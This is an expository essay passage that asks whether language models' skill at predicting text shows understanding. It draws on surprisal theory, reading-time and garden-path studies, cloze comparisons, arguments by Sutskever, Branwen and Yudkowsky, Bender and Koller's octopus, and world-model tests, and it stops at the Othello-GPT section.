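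A pupil can fill the first two gaps with "say" and "at" from the sentence alone, and would do just as well if the sentences were in random order. Only the last gap requires the pupil to connect one sentence with another. Even then, a pupil who wrote "pot" would lose the point under strict marking, though they had followed the story fairly well.

Scores on such a test should still correlate with scores on other reading tests, because fluent pupils will fill most of the gaps and pupils who barely know English will struggle with all of them. The scores would correlate even if none of the gaps tested whether pupils could follow a story. To test that, a teacher can remove words that depend on earlier sentences and accept reasonable synonyms, or ask questions about the story.

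If an ordinary reader correctly fills a gap like the last one in an unfamiliar text, that is good evidence of comprehension, because the reader has few other ways to find the answer. An overall score is weaker evidence because it also counts many gaps that require only grammar or familiar phrases. A wrong guess is very weak evidence of misunderstanding, because even readers who understand ordinary prose perfectly well guess most of its words wrong.

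Even a high prediction score is weak evidence of understanding if the reader could get the words right another way. An opera singer who has memorised an aria in Czech could supply nearly every next word without speaking the language. We would have to ask the singer what the aria was about to find out whether they understood it.

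## Do models that predict better also predict more like people?

A model could be far better than people at predicting words, yet the same words could be easy or hard for both. If the models that predict best also made the most human-like predictions, that would be some reason to think that they process language as people do. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' surprisals with people's reading times for each word, and models' probabilities with people's answers in cloze tasks. Larger models match people's cloze answers better but their reading times worse.

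### Surprisal theory

The comparison with reading times rests on surprisal theory, which holds that the time a word takes to read rises in proportion to its surprisal. Hale, in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), used the theory to explain why people struggle with "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get confused when they reach "fell". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out.

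Hale's program keeps every structure that its grammar allows, each with a probability based on how often its rules occur in a sample of newspaper text. Each new word eliminates some structures, and the more probability those structures had, the harder the word should be to read. In a small grammar that Hale wrote for this sentence, no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit, but "fell" has 5.9 bits because it eliminates every structure in which "raced" is the main verb. This explains the difficulty without the separate repair assumed by the older view, in which a reader builds one structure, finds at "fell" that it doesn't work, and goes back to fix it.

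Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave a deeper reason why surprisal might matter. Levy treats understanding half a sentence as giving a probability to each structure that the whole sentence might turn out to have. A new word changes those probabilities, and the effort of reading it depends on how much they change:

effort = Σ new(T) × log₂ (new(T) ÷ old(T))

The sum runs over the structures T that are still possible. Suppose a reader is considering four structures, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the next word fits only the last two. The word had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. Once it appears, the two remaining structures each have a probability of 1/2, four times their earlier probability. The effort is 1/2 × log₂ 4 + 1/2 × log₂ 4, which is also 2 bits. The two quantities are always equal because every surviving structure's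 probability grows by the same factor, 1 divided by the probability of the word.

If Levy is right, surprisal can affect reading even when readers never guess a particular word. They only need to keep track of what the sentence might mean so far, which implicitly gives them expectations about the next word. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the evidence that people can rarely name the next word of ordinary prose.

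Small probabilities also matter in this theory. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should take longer to read than one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the difference should be the same as between a word with a probability of 1 in 10 and a word that is certain to come next. Cloze counts can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, so researchers now usually take surprisals from a language model.

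### How researchers measure the fit

To measure how well a model's surprisals match reading times, researchers use regression, which finds the formula that best estimates one quantity from others. They first estimate each word's reading time from features such as the word's length and position in the sentence. Then they add the model's surprisal and see how much the estimates improve.

Researchers usually measure improvement by the gain in log-likelihood. A regression assigns probabilities to a range of possible reading times for each word, and its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the times the researchers recorded. Suppose a regression without surprisal predicts that a reader will spend 300 milliseconds on a word, with a typical error of 100, and the reader spends 400. If adding surprisal raises the prediction to 350, the recorded time becomes about 1.45 times as probable, and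 the log-likelihood rises by 0.375, the natural logarithm of that ratio. Researchers add up these changes over every word and reader. Real gains are much smaller on average, because the same person's reading times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the text.

The regression also estimates how many milliseconds correspond to each bit, so a model whose surprisals were all half as large as another's would fit equally well, with twice as many milliseconds per bit. Lower surprisals overall therefore don't automatically give a superhuman predictor a poor fit. Its fit gets worse only if its surprisals vary from word to word in a way that people's surprise does not.

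### Better predictors, worse fit

Until about 2021, studies consistently found that models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Meta's OPT), ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In each family, the smallest model fitted reading times best, and every larger model predicted the text better but fitted the reading times worse. This held for both sets of reading times they used, one from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories and one from an eye-tracking study of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

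The misfit was greatest for nouns and adjectives, especially names. The largest models' average surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits below that of the smallest models. On modal verbs such as "would", the difference was less than 1 bit. This uneven drop makes predicted reading times too long for some words and too short for others. Suppose readers spend an extra 8 milliseconds on "would" and an extra 40 on a surname. If a small model gives these words surprisals of 2 and 10 bits, a rate of 4 milliseconds per bit fits both exactly. If a larger model gives them 2 and 4 bits, no single rate fits both. The best compromise, 8.8 milliseconds per bit, predicts about 18 milliseconds for "would", which is too long, and 35 for the surname, which is too short. Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error in their data.

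The models' superior memory probably explains much of this, but names may also be slow to read for another reason. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that people take longer to process a name such as "Elvis Presley" than a phrase such as "a singer", because the name brings more associations to mind. "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis", for both people and models. If people still slow down there, the misfit is partly because surprisal doesn't capture everything that takes a reader time.

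Earlier studies had used smaller models trained on less text, so both findings could be right. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, looked for the turning point using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved during training. Across eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, most models fitted human reading times best after about two billion tokens. Size made no consistent difference at that point, but by the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, each model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

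Oh and Schuler also trained much smaller networks. Among the smallest, which lacked the capacity to become superhuman, better prediction still went with a better fit, as in the earlier studies. Oh and Linzen later found the same rise and fall in a wider range of models, but they used the same two sets of readers, so their analysis doesn't show how well the pattern holds for other people and texts. Large models' familiarity with the test passages doesn't seem to be the cause, because the decline also appears in models whose training text barely overlaps with those passages.

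Two billion tokens is more than ten times as much language as an English-speaking child has encountered by the age of twelve. A model learns differently from a child and may need more text to acquire the same expectations, so the peak is weak evidence of how much experience human readers draw on.

### Larger models match people's answers better

Jacobs and Grobol compared Pythia models with people's answers to the sentences that Peelle and colleagues collected, and found no such reversal with size. From 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models generally ranked people's answers in an order closer to people's own. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for instance, the five most likely tokens for a 160-million-parameter model included "new" and "pest". The largest model's top five instead included "colony" and fragments that could begin "hive" and "wasp".

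Even the best match was not close. The largest model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with cloze probabilities, so they account for about a quarter of the variation. The model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people produced.

Part of that gap may come from the task. People were finishing a sentence with one word, but nothing in the model's input showed that the sentence would end there. For example, "new" could reasonably follow "encountering a" but would be a bad last word. Jacobs and Grobol partly checked this by counting only the words that people had given and rescaling the model's probabilities for them to add up to 1. The model still assigned too little probability to most of people's answers, though it may have assigned slightly too much to the most common ones.

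If the race account of cloze answers is right, people's answers may also exaggerate their confidence, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

### Why size helps one match and harms the other

Jacobs and Grobol suggest that the two tasks draw on different kinds of knowledge. People filling in a blank have time to consider the meaning of the whole sentence, while people reading may depend more on which words commonly follow the last few. Larger models seem to rely less on such short sequences. When Jacobs and Grobol compared the models' rankings with those from a program that counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. People's answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the same program, so a model that relies less on short sequences could easily come closer to people's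 answers while moving away from their reading times.

The texts probably matter too. Psychologists wrote the cloze sentences about everyday things like bees, so a model's ability to predict obscure surnames doesn't affect how well it matches people's answers. The reading-time studies used stories and newspaper editorials, where that ability leads the model to give higher probabilities to words that slow people down. Comparing the same models with cloze answers and reading times from the same ordinary passages would help separate the two explanations.

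A model's probabilities usually predict reading times better than people's own answers do. Nair and Oh compared cloze surprisal with surprisal from GPT-2 small on six reading measures from three collections of texts. GPT-2 surprisal was the better predictor of all four eye-tracking measures. Neither predicted the two key-press measures well, and the difference between them there was not significant.

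This could mean that GPT-2's predictions match readers' expectations better than the readers' own answers do. Nair and Oh also considered explanations less favorable to GPT-2. They tested three of these, each time removing a possible advantage from GPT-2 and measuring the fit again.

- Cloze probabilities are coarse. The researchers drew as many random words from GPT-2's predictions at each position as there were human answers, and used the counts in place of its exact probabilities.
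- GPT-2 can give different probabilities to "couch" and "sofa", whereas a reader who expects one may find the other just as easy. The researchers sorted the model's vocabulary into 80 groups of related tokens and gave each token the total probability of its group.
- People rarely offer uncommon words as answers, though they have to read them. The researchers stopped GPT-2 from distinguishing between tokens that occur less than ten times per million words.

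All three changes significantly worsened GPT-2's fit. When limited to as many samples as there were human answers, GPT-2 no longer beat cloze surprisal, so at least part of its advantage comes from exact probabilities rather than better expectations. With enough human answers, cloze surprisal might fit as well as GPT-2 does.

The other two results are harder to interpret, because almost any loss of information would make the fit worse. Sorting about 50,000 tokens into 80 groups erases much more than the difference between "couch" and "sofa". Using up to 1,000 groups gave similar results, but even 1,000 groups would average about 50 tokens each. The experiment shows that fine distinctions help GPT-2 estimate reading times, but Nair and Oh acknowledge that it is still unknown whether readers make the same distinctions.

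### Where readers go back

Ordinary prose contains few sentences as hard as the one about the horse, so it is a weak test of whether surprisal explains serious difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, using eye-tracking data from 368 people. One sentence began "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation". A reader who takes "sent" as the main verb finds out at "deserves" that this is wrong. The control sentence began "The suspect who was sent the file deserves", where "who was" prevents the mistake.

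The researchers used 409 sets of surprisals, many of them from different versions of the same model. For each set, they estimated from ordinary sentences how much each bit of surprisal affected people's reading, then used that relation to predict the extra difficulty of the garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is the whole explanation, the relation should be the same in both kinds of sentence.

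The table gives the average differences between three types of garden-path sentence and their controls. "Best model" means the model whose prediction came closest to people's behaviour, and the key word is the one that rules out the first interpretation.

| Effect of the ambiguity | People, key word | Best model, key word | People, next word | Best model, next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, if the reader then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
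| Increase in how often readers looked back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time before getting past the word, if the reader looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the small delay fairly well when readers kept going, but it accounted for almost none of the extra time when they went back. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine delay caused by an unexpected word, while going back reflects a separate process that begins when the reader fails to fit the word into the sentence. Paape (2026) similarly uses a statistical model of reading that separates how likely readers are to be misled from how much being misled and reanalysing the sentence each slow them down.

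Defenders of surprisal theory can answer that the models underestimate how surprising people find some words, and that people may find "deserves" far more surprising than any model does. But even on generous assumptions, the key word would need about 34 bits more surprisal in the ambiguous sentence than in the control to produce the low end of people's rereading time. That would make it about 17 billion times less probable. The model used for this calculation gave no word in the experimental sentences more than 25 bits of surprisal.

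Timkey and colleagues also checked whether each bit of surprisal slows readers more when a word is very surprising. They compared garden-path words with ordinary words that had the same GPT-2 surprisal. After words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who looked back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No rule that predicts reading time from GPT-2's surprisal alone could produce both averages.

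Larger models, and those with more training, predicted even smaller effects. In earlier work, Oh and Linzen suggested that models have so little trouble with garden-path sentences because their memory allows them to consider several structures at once. The new study, which they also worked on, gives that idea little support. Models did no better when they forgot some of the earlier words or when they could keep only a few structures at a time.

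Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) sided with the defenders in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences to make its surprisals match people's reading times, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and key words. Before this training, GPT-2 small captured 7% to 19% of people's slowdown just after the key word, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it captured 73% to 83%. Its surprisals also fitted reading times for ordinary prose better, even though it predicted text less well, with its perplexity on one collection of stories rising from 53 to 80.

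This method could not produce every kind of difficulty. People slow down at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", compared with "the reporter that attacked the senator". Researchers usually attribute this to memory rather than prediction. After similar training on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of that effect, and in most cases the fit to ordinary reading worsened.

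Yoshida and colleagues showed that one set of word probabilities can account for most of the slowdown in garden-path sentences as well as for ordinary reading. This answers the claim that no such set exists. The result is much weaker evidence that readers have those probabilities, because the researchers derived them from the reading times that the theory is supposed to explain. They worry that if any training is allowed, no result could ever refute surprisal theory. Their data also came from readers who pressed keys to move through the text and could not look back, so the result doesn't explain the rereading that Timkey and colleagues measured.

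### Matches with brain recordings

Researchers have also estimated people's recorded brain activity from numbers inside a model that processes the same text, much as Goldstein and colleagues did in the podcast study. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared many models and found that better next-word predictors tended to match brain recordings better. They took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain processes language. Later studies have differed on whether the match keeps improving or levels off as models grow.

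Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed another explanation in *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024). To predict text well, a network must learn many of its features, such as which words are nouns and what the passage is about. The same features are useful for understanding, translating or answering questions. A brain that represented them only to understand language would therefore still resemble a network that learned them to predict text. If so, the match is evidence that models and brains represent some of the same information, but not that they use it for the same purpose.

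### Human-like scores and understanding

A model can match people's reading times without working as people do. Levy points out that if surprisal theory is true, any two systems that assign the same probabilities to words will predict the same reading difficulty, however they represent the sentence. Even a table of word pairs can partly match reading times. A 2003 study that Levy discusses found that the probability of a word given only the word before it helped to predict how long people looked at words in newspaper articles. Levy warned against concluding from this that readers keep track of word pairs, and the result is even weaker evidence that a table of word pairs understands the articles.

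The smallest OPT model matches human reading times better than one more than 500 times its size, and a Pythia model matches them best after less than 1% of its training. Hardly anyone would conclude that the smaller OPT model understands text better, or that the Pythia model understands it best that early, so people who cite a good match as evidence of understanding need some other reason to connect the two.

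We also can't infer that a system cannot comprehend sentences just because it doesn't process them like a person. People differ in how much they anticipate, and some who anticipate little understand perfectly well. Rereading doesn't guarantee understanding either, since people often misread garden-path sentences even after going back over them. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) found no support for the idea that readers return to the parts they need to reanalyse, and proposed that they are more often confirming an interpretation than revising one. Other eye-tracking work has found more targeted rereading, so this is still in dispute.

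A standard transformer couldn't show the human pattern directly. It does the same amount of computation for every token and never has to go back to earlier words, because its records of them remain available. Low surprisal at the key word could mean that the model had kept the right structure as a possibility from the start or, as with the nested sentence about the rat, only that it predicted some verb.

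These results count against the more specific claim that models understand sentences in the same way as people. When an interpretation fails, people appear to do something that next-word probabilities do not capture, at least in models trained on text alone. But to find out only whether a model has understood a sentence, it is better to ask it about the sentence. For example, a reader or model that has understood Paape's sentence beginning "While the team trained the striker wondered" will not say that the team trained the striker.

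## Why might predicting text well require knowing about the world?

A model may process a story differently from a human reader and still understand it. Another argument for linking prediction to understanding does not compare models with people. The argument is that some words depend so heavily on what is happening in a text that any system would have to work that out to predict them well.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made this argument in a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* He imagined the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the culprit. A very good predictor might narrow the name down to two or three suspects, which Sutskever thought impossible without "really going deep into the meaning of the novel". He called the link between prediction and understanding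 "intuitive". He also cared about prediction because loss is easy to measure and reduce, while understanding is hard to define.

Sutskever repeated the example in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he makes the more general claim that text is "a projection of the world". He argues that a network has to learn about the people and events that produced the text to predict it accurately.

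Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said more bluntly in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". As a test, he typed a riddle into GPT-4. In the riddle, the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint would fade to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. This is good evidence that GPT-4 understood the riddle, but weaker evidence for Hinton's claim about prediction, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to give helpful answers.

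### From the text to what produced it

Text has causes: a weather report depends on the weather, and a confession depends on what someone did and what they are willing to admit. Readers can't see these causes, so they have to infer them from the text.

The best possible prediction depends on the hidden state. If s stands for each state that the text so far allows, then

P(next word | text) = Σ P(s | text) × P(next word | text, s)

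In the detective novel, s is the identity of the culprit. Suppose the clues make it 90% likely that the doctor did it, and the detective always names the true culprit. A predictor then minimizes its expected loss by giving the doctor's name a probability of 0.9. A predictor that reliably found the best probabilities in new novels would give the same answers as a good detective.

A predictor could in principle look up the right answers in a memorised table, but such a table would soon become impossibly large. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates this with arithmetic. A network can store thousands of sums as separate facts, but there are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and a general method of addition takes up far less room. Branwen argues that training on enough varied text therefore favours networks that have learned the method. By the same reasoning,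 a network that has to predict the endings of many novels would do better by tracking motives and alibis than by memorising each ending.

A mathematical result supports the idea that mistakes about the plot raise the loss. Suppose a model's mystery stories often end by naming someone whom the clues have ruled out. A program that checked endings against clues could then distinguish the model's stories from human ones. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if such a program exists, the model's next-token loss can be reduced. A model whose loss could fall no further would therefore not make such mistakes. The result leaves open whether a model that merely predicts well makes them.

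### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model of human text could become cleverer than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever writes the list can pick 53 and 61 and multiply them, but a predictor sees 3,233 first and has the harder task of finding its factors. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor the products of large primes, but their training would reward them if they did.

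Predicting ordinary writing can be harder than producing it. Scientists report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a predictor has to anticipate the result from the description of the method. People make mistakes without trying to, but predicting a particular mistake takes some knowledge of the person who makes it. A writer may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

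Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that a system that learned it would probably not think as people do. Some commenters agreed that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, but thought his post claimed too much. One objected that its title describes what GPTs are, while its argument concerns only their training task. Another noted that practically every task, including chess, leaves room to do better than people. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant "harder" only in this sense. His claim counters the idea that human ability limits what models can learn from human text, but it doesn't show how much any particular model has learned.

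### What one deduction is worth

Sutskever's argument is about a nearly ideal predictor. The experiments with volunteers show only that models predict better than people, who are far from ideal predictors. A model may be able to outperform them without reasoning from clues as a detective would.

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on who the culprit is, and there are eight suspects. A predictor that can't narrow them down gives each a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal at the culprit's name is 3 bits. One that has worked out who did it and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. The deduction lowers the surprisal by 2.85 bits, but only once every 10,000 tokens, so it reduces the average loss by less than 0.0003 bits per token.

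Trivial knowledge can lower the loss more than solving every crime would. For example, knowing how often a website prefers "said" to "says" saved about half a bit at each choice between them. If one token in 1,000 is such a choice, this knowledge lowers the loss by about 0.0005 bits per token, almost twice as much as solving the crimes. Using a larger model can lower the loss far more. On Greene's news articles, the largest Qwen3 model tested needed 0.2 fewer bits per byte than the smallest. At four characters per token, that is about 0.8 bits per token, or roughly 2,800 times the reduction from solving the crimes.

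Such a small saving would also be very hard to detect. If the difference between two models' surprisals had a standard deviation of 1 bit across tokens, a test would need about 12 million tokens to reduce the random error in the average difference to the size of the saving. By comparison, the players in the accuracy game made 18,530 guesses.

A model could therefore beat people on average loss while guessing at random among the suspects. Even a correct guess wouldn't prove that the model understood the plot, because it might have seen a summary in training or learned that the culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest. Detective novelists also try to surprise their readers, so someone can follow every page and still guess wrong, which means a wrong guess wouldn't prove a lack of understanding.

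### Are the last gains the deepest?

One reply, from Branwen's essay, is that we should expect to find reasoning in tiny improvements in loss. In the essay's example, a network that has learned nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, the network has learned enough about how words go together for its sentences to start making sense. Branwen gives these figures only as illustrations, but it is plausible that each stage is harder than the one before and saves less.

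One of the essay's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A network that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has a surprisal of 1 bit on the pronoun. That is only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, though any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Forgetting that someone in a story has died adds even less to the average. Branwen argues that once a network has learned everything easy, it can improve only by getting such things right.

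The essay used human prediction as its target, estimated at about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits better than the models. Branwen attributed the gap to abilities such as causal reasoning, common sense and working out other people's motives. He asked how anyone could deny that a model truly understood if it predicted every text as well as a person could.

This target was much too demanding as an estimate of what people can do. It is close to the lower of Shannon's two bounds, while the best of Cover and King's bettors reached only 1.26 bits. In a footnote, Branwen also estimated the gap between GPT-3 and people, warning that the two available human figures were weak. Shlegeris and colleagues later traced one to an extrapolation and the other to what was probably a guess. Branwen's best guess was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, and that closing the gap would take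 2.2 million times as much computation. Two years later, GPT-3 beat human players by a wide margin.

Small models have since gone below 0.7 as well. Greene measured a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters at 0.66 bits per byte on the news articles and 0.61 on a papal encyclical from 2026. The comparison is rough because these texts differ from Shannon's. Still, few people would conclude that this model understands everything a person does. People's better comprehension did not give them a lower average loss, so matching their loss is poor evidence that a model understands as much as they do.

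Branwen could still be right about the order in which models learn. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the steady fall in loss as models grow to the structure of natural data, which contain increasing numbers of increasingly rare features. Some rare features may require deduction, but others are obscure surnames or song lyrics, and the average loss doesn't show which kind a model has learned. Branwen recognised that a model might keep "absorbing more and more literal data and facts" and never learn to reason, and gave this as one reason for doubt. The essay's evidence that this had not happened came largely from GPT-3's abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples.

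Even rare deductions can provide plenty of training examples. If one token in 10,000 depended on a deduction, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see a billion examples. But rewarding a deduction doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with a simple puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several paths leading out from the centre, and has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal.

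During training, however, the model's input includes the correct path up to each point it has to predict. After the first step, it can find the next point by looking up which one connects to the last. Once it has learned this shortcut, training does little to teach it the only hard step, choosing the right path at the start. With five paths, a model that had learned only the shortcut would get the first point right a fifth of the time and every later point right. A transformer and a network of a different design both failed in this way. In some settings, training the model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem.

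In a detective novel, a model can likewise predict the culprit's name by copying it once the detective has revealed it, so only the first mention tests whether the model has solved the crime.

### The octopus

A more fundamental objection is that text alone can't teach a system what words mean, however low its loss. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can reply in place of one of the speakers. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what the messages mean, because it has never seen the islands. They also expected it to give itself away on more complicated queries, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and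 Koller's Octopus*.

Researchers can test that expectation about comprehension by asking models hard questions, but even perfect answers would not refute the claim about meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that claim if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and something outside language, since a system that encounters only language has no access to what lies outside it. The claim does not follow under some other common definitions of meaning. The octopus example is therefore a better argument against grounded understanding than against comprehension.

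In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce text without knowing what it means, even though people can interpret it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that this is separate from the claim that models only predict the next token. Parrots copy sounds rather than predict words, but a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning.

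### How much of the world gets into text?

The main reply to the octopus argument is that text carries information about the world because the world helped to shape it. Sutskever's example is that networks that had never seen an image could still tell that red is more like orange than like blue, presumably because people's descriptions of coloured things reflect these similarities. He thought networks learn such things faster from images, but enough text can make up for much of the difference. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites evidence that models' internal representations of colours and directions have largely the same structure as the colours and directions themselves.

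*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) answers Bender and Koller by arguing that representations learned separately from text, images and sound share much of their structure. If the octopus knew what the items in one representation referred to, perhaps from its own eyesight, and knew how to convert between that representation and the one learned from text, it could work out what the words referred to.

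But the octopus needs that starting point, because structure shows how things are related, not which things they are. A metro map without names could fit two cities whose lines have the same layout. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that appeals to shared structure still face a version of the octopus problem. It adds that the thought experiment is strongest if we assume that a representation can be about the world only through causal or informational links to it.

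There is also a limit on how well any system can tell what a speaker means from words alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab". If M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

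The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning given only the words. H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose "Slab!" is equally likely to be any of four requests or warnings, and everyone on the building site knows which it is. Someone who has only the word is uncertain by 2 bits, all of it due to the missing context, and can't expect to be right more than a quarter of the time, however much text they train on.

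The same limit applies to a person who finds the word "Slab!" on a piece of paper, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model usually has access to that. People write much of their text for strangers who can't see what they see. A detective novelist has to put the clues on the page because human readers have only the text.

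### What "only predicts the next token" leaves out

Training a model to predict the next token can produce any internal method that predicts well. For example, Claude predicts where a line of text will break by tracking how many characters the line has so far and comparing that count with the expected length. Some critics argue that a model can't reason or understand because it only predicts the next token, but this confuses what training rewarded with how the network makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the mistake to thinking that people can't really do mathematics because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, even though they solve equations without thinking about reproduction.

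Astral Codex Ten also argues that people are predictors, because their brains learn by predicting what they will sense. This argument relies on predictive coding, which researchers still dispute as an account of how people process language, but the comparison with evolution does not depend on it.

Training also rewards looking beyond the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that thinking about the rest of a chess game helps to predict the next move. In a transformer, later predictions can also use what the network computed at earlier tokens, so training adjusts those computations to help with later predictions. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), this is how a model can learn to represent things that don't help predict the next token.

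Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" is also a poor explanation of what it can do. They imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that description can't explain why the baseball system can answer questions about the pitchers of the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. To explain the difference, we have to describe what each system has learned.

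They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy once the manufacturer started adding colours and making moulds for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant. As far as Grzankowski and colleagues can tell, the company has not changed the basic product to suit that use, so they still consider it a water displacer. They think chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

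This is a good reason not to call a chatbot only a next-token predictor, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understands its answers, because developers could also train a system to sound knowledgeable. The training task is weak evidence for or against understanding, and we learn more from testing what a model can do and examining how it does it.

Post-training also makes models less like the octopus. People's ratings of a model's answers carry information about whether it communicated successfully, which, as Cheng and Cotterell note, raw text doesn't contain. Sutskever said in 2023 that post-training shapes how a model behaves and doesn't teach it new knowledge. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as solving science problems, so his description is now incomplete.

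Tools give models further contact with the world. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with at most 0.44 for models without tools. Some of the tokens GeneGPT produces are database queries, and the results become part of the text from which it predicts the next token. An octopus that could likewise send out questions and check the answers would not depend only on overheard messages.

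## Do models trained to predict build models of the world?

Researchers test whether a network that predicts well keeps track of the situation or relies on shortcuts by training small models on sequences from worlds they understand completely, such as a board game or a street map. At every step, they can compare the model's predictions and internal state with the true state of that world. Some of these networks learned accurate world models, while others predicted almost perfectly despite having poor ones.

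### Two routes to one street corner

If two taxis start at the same corner of a city with a regular street grid, and one drives north, north and east while the other drives east, north and north, they arrive at the same corner. Every route open to one is then open to the other. A third taxi that starts with them and drives north three times arrives somewhere else. It may have the same choices as the others at the next turn, but if all three keep making the same turns, it may reach a dead end a few blocks later when the others do not.

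Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test with two parts:

- **Compression:** after two histories that lead to the same state, the model must allow the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** after two histories that lead to different states, the model must recognise the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

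The test works for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It draws on a theorem from the 1950s, which implies that any two distinct states in such a world differ in at least one continuation, which may be long.

Checking only the next move can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. A model that allowed exactly the legal tokens after every possible history would have to pass the whole test, but one that is right 99% of the time may still be far from passing.

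### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known positive result comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The colours on the board, and therefore the legal moves, depend on the whole history of the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorise, yet it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

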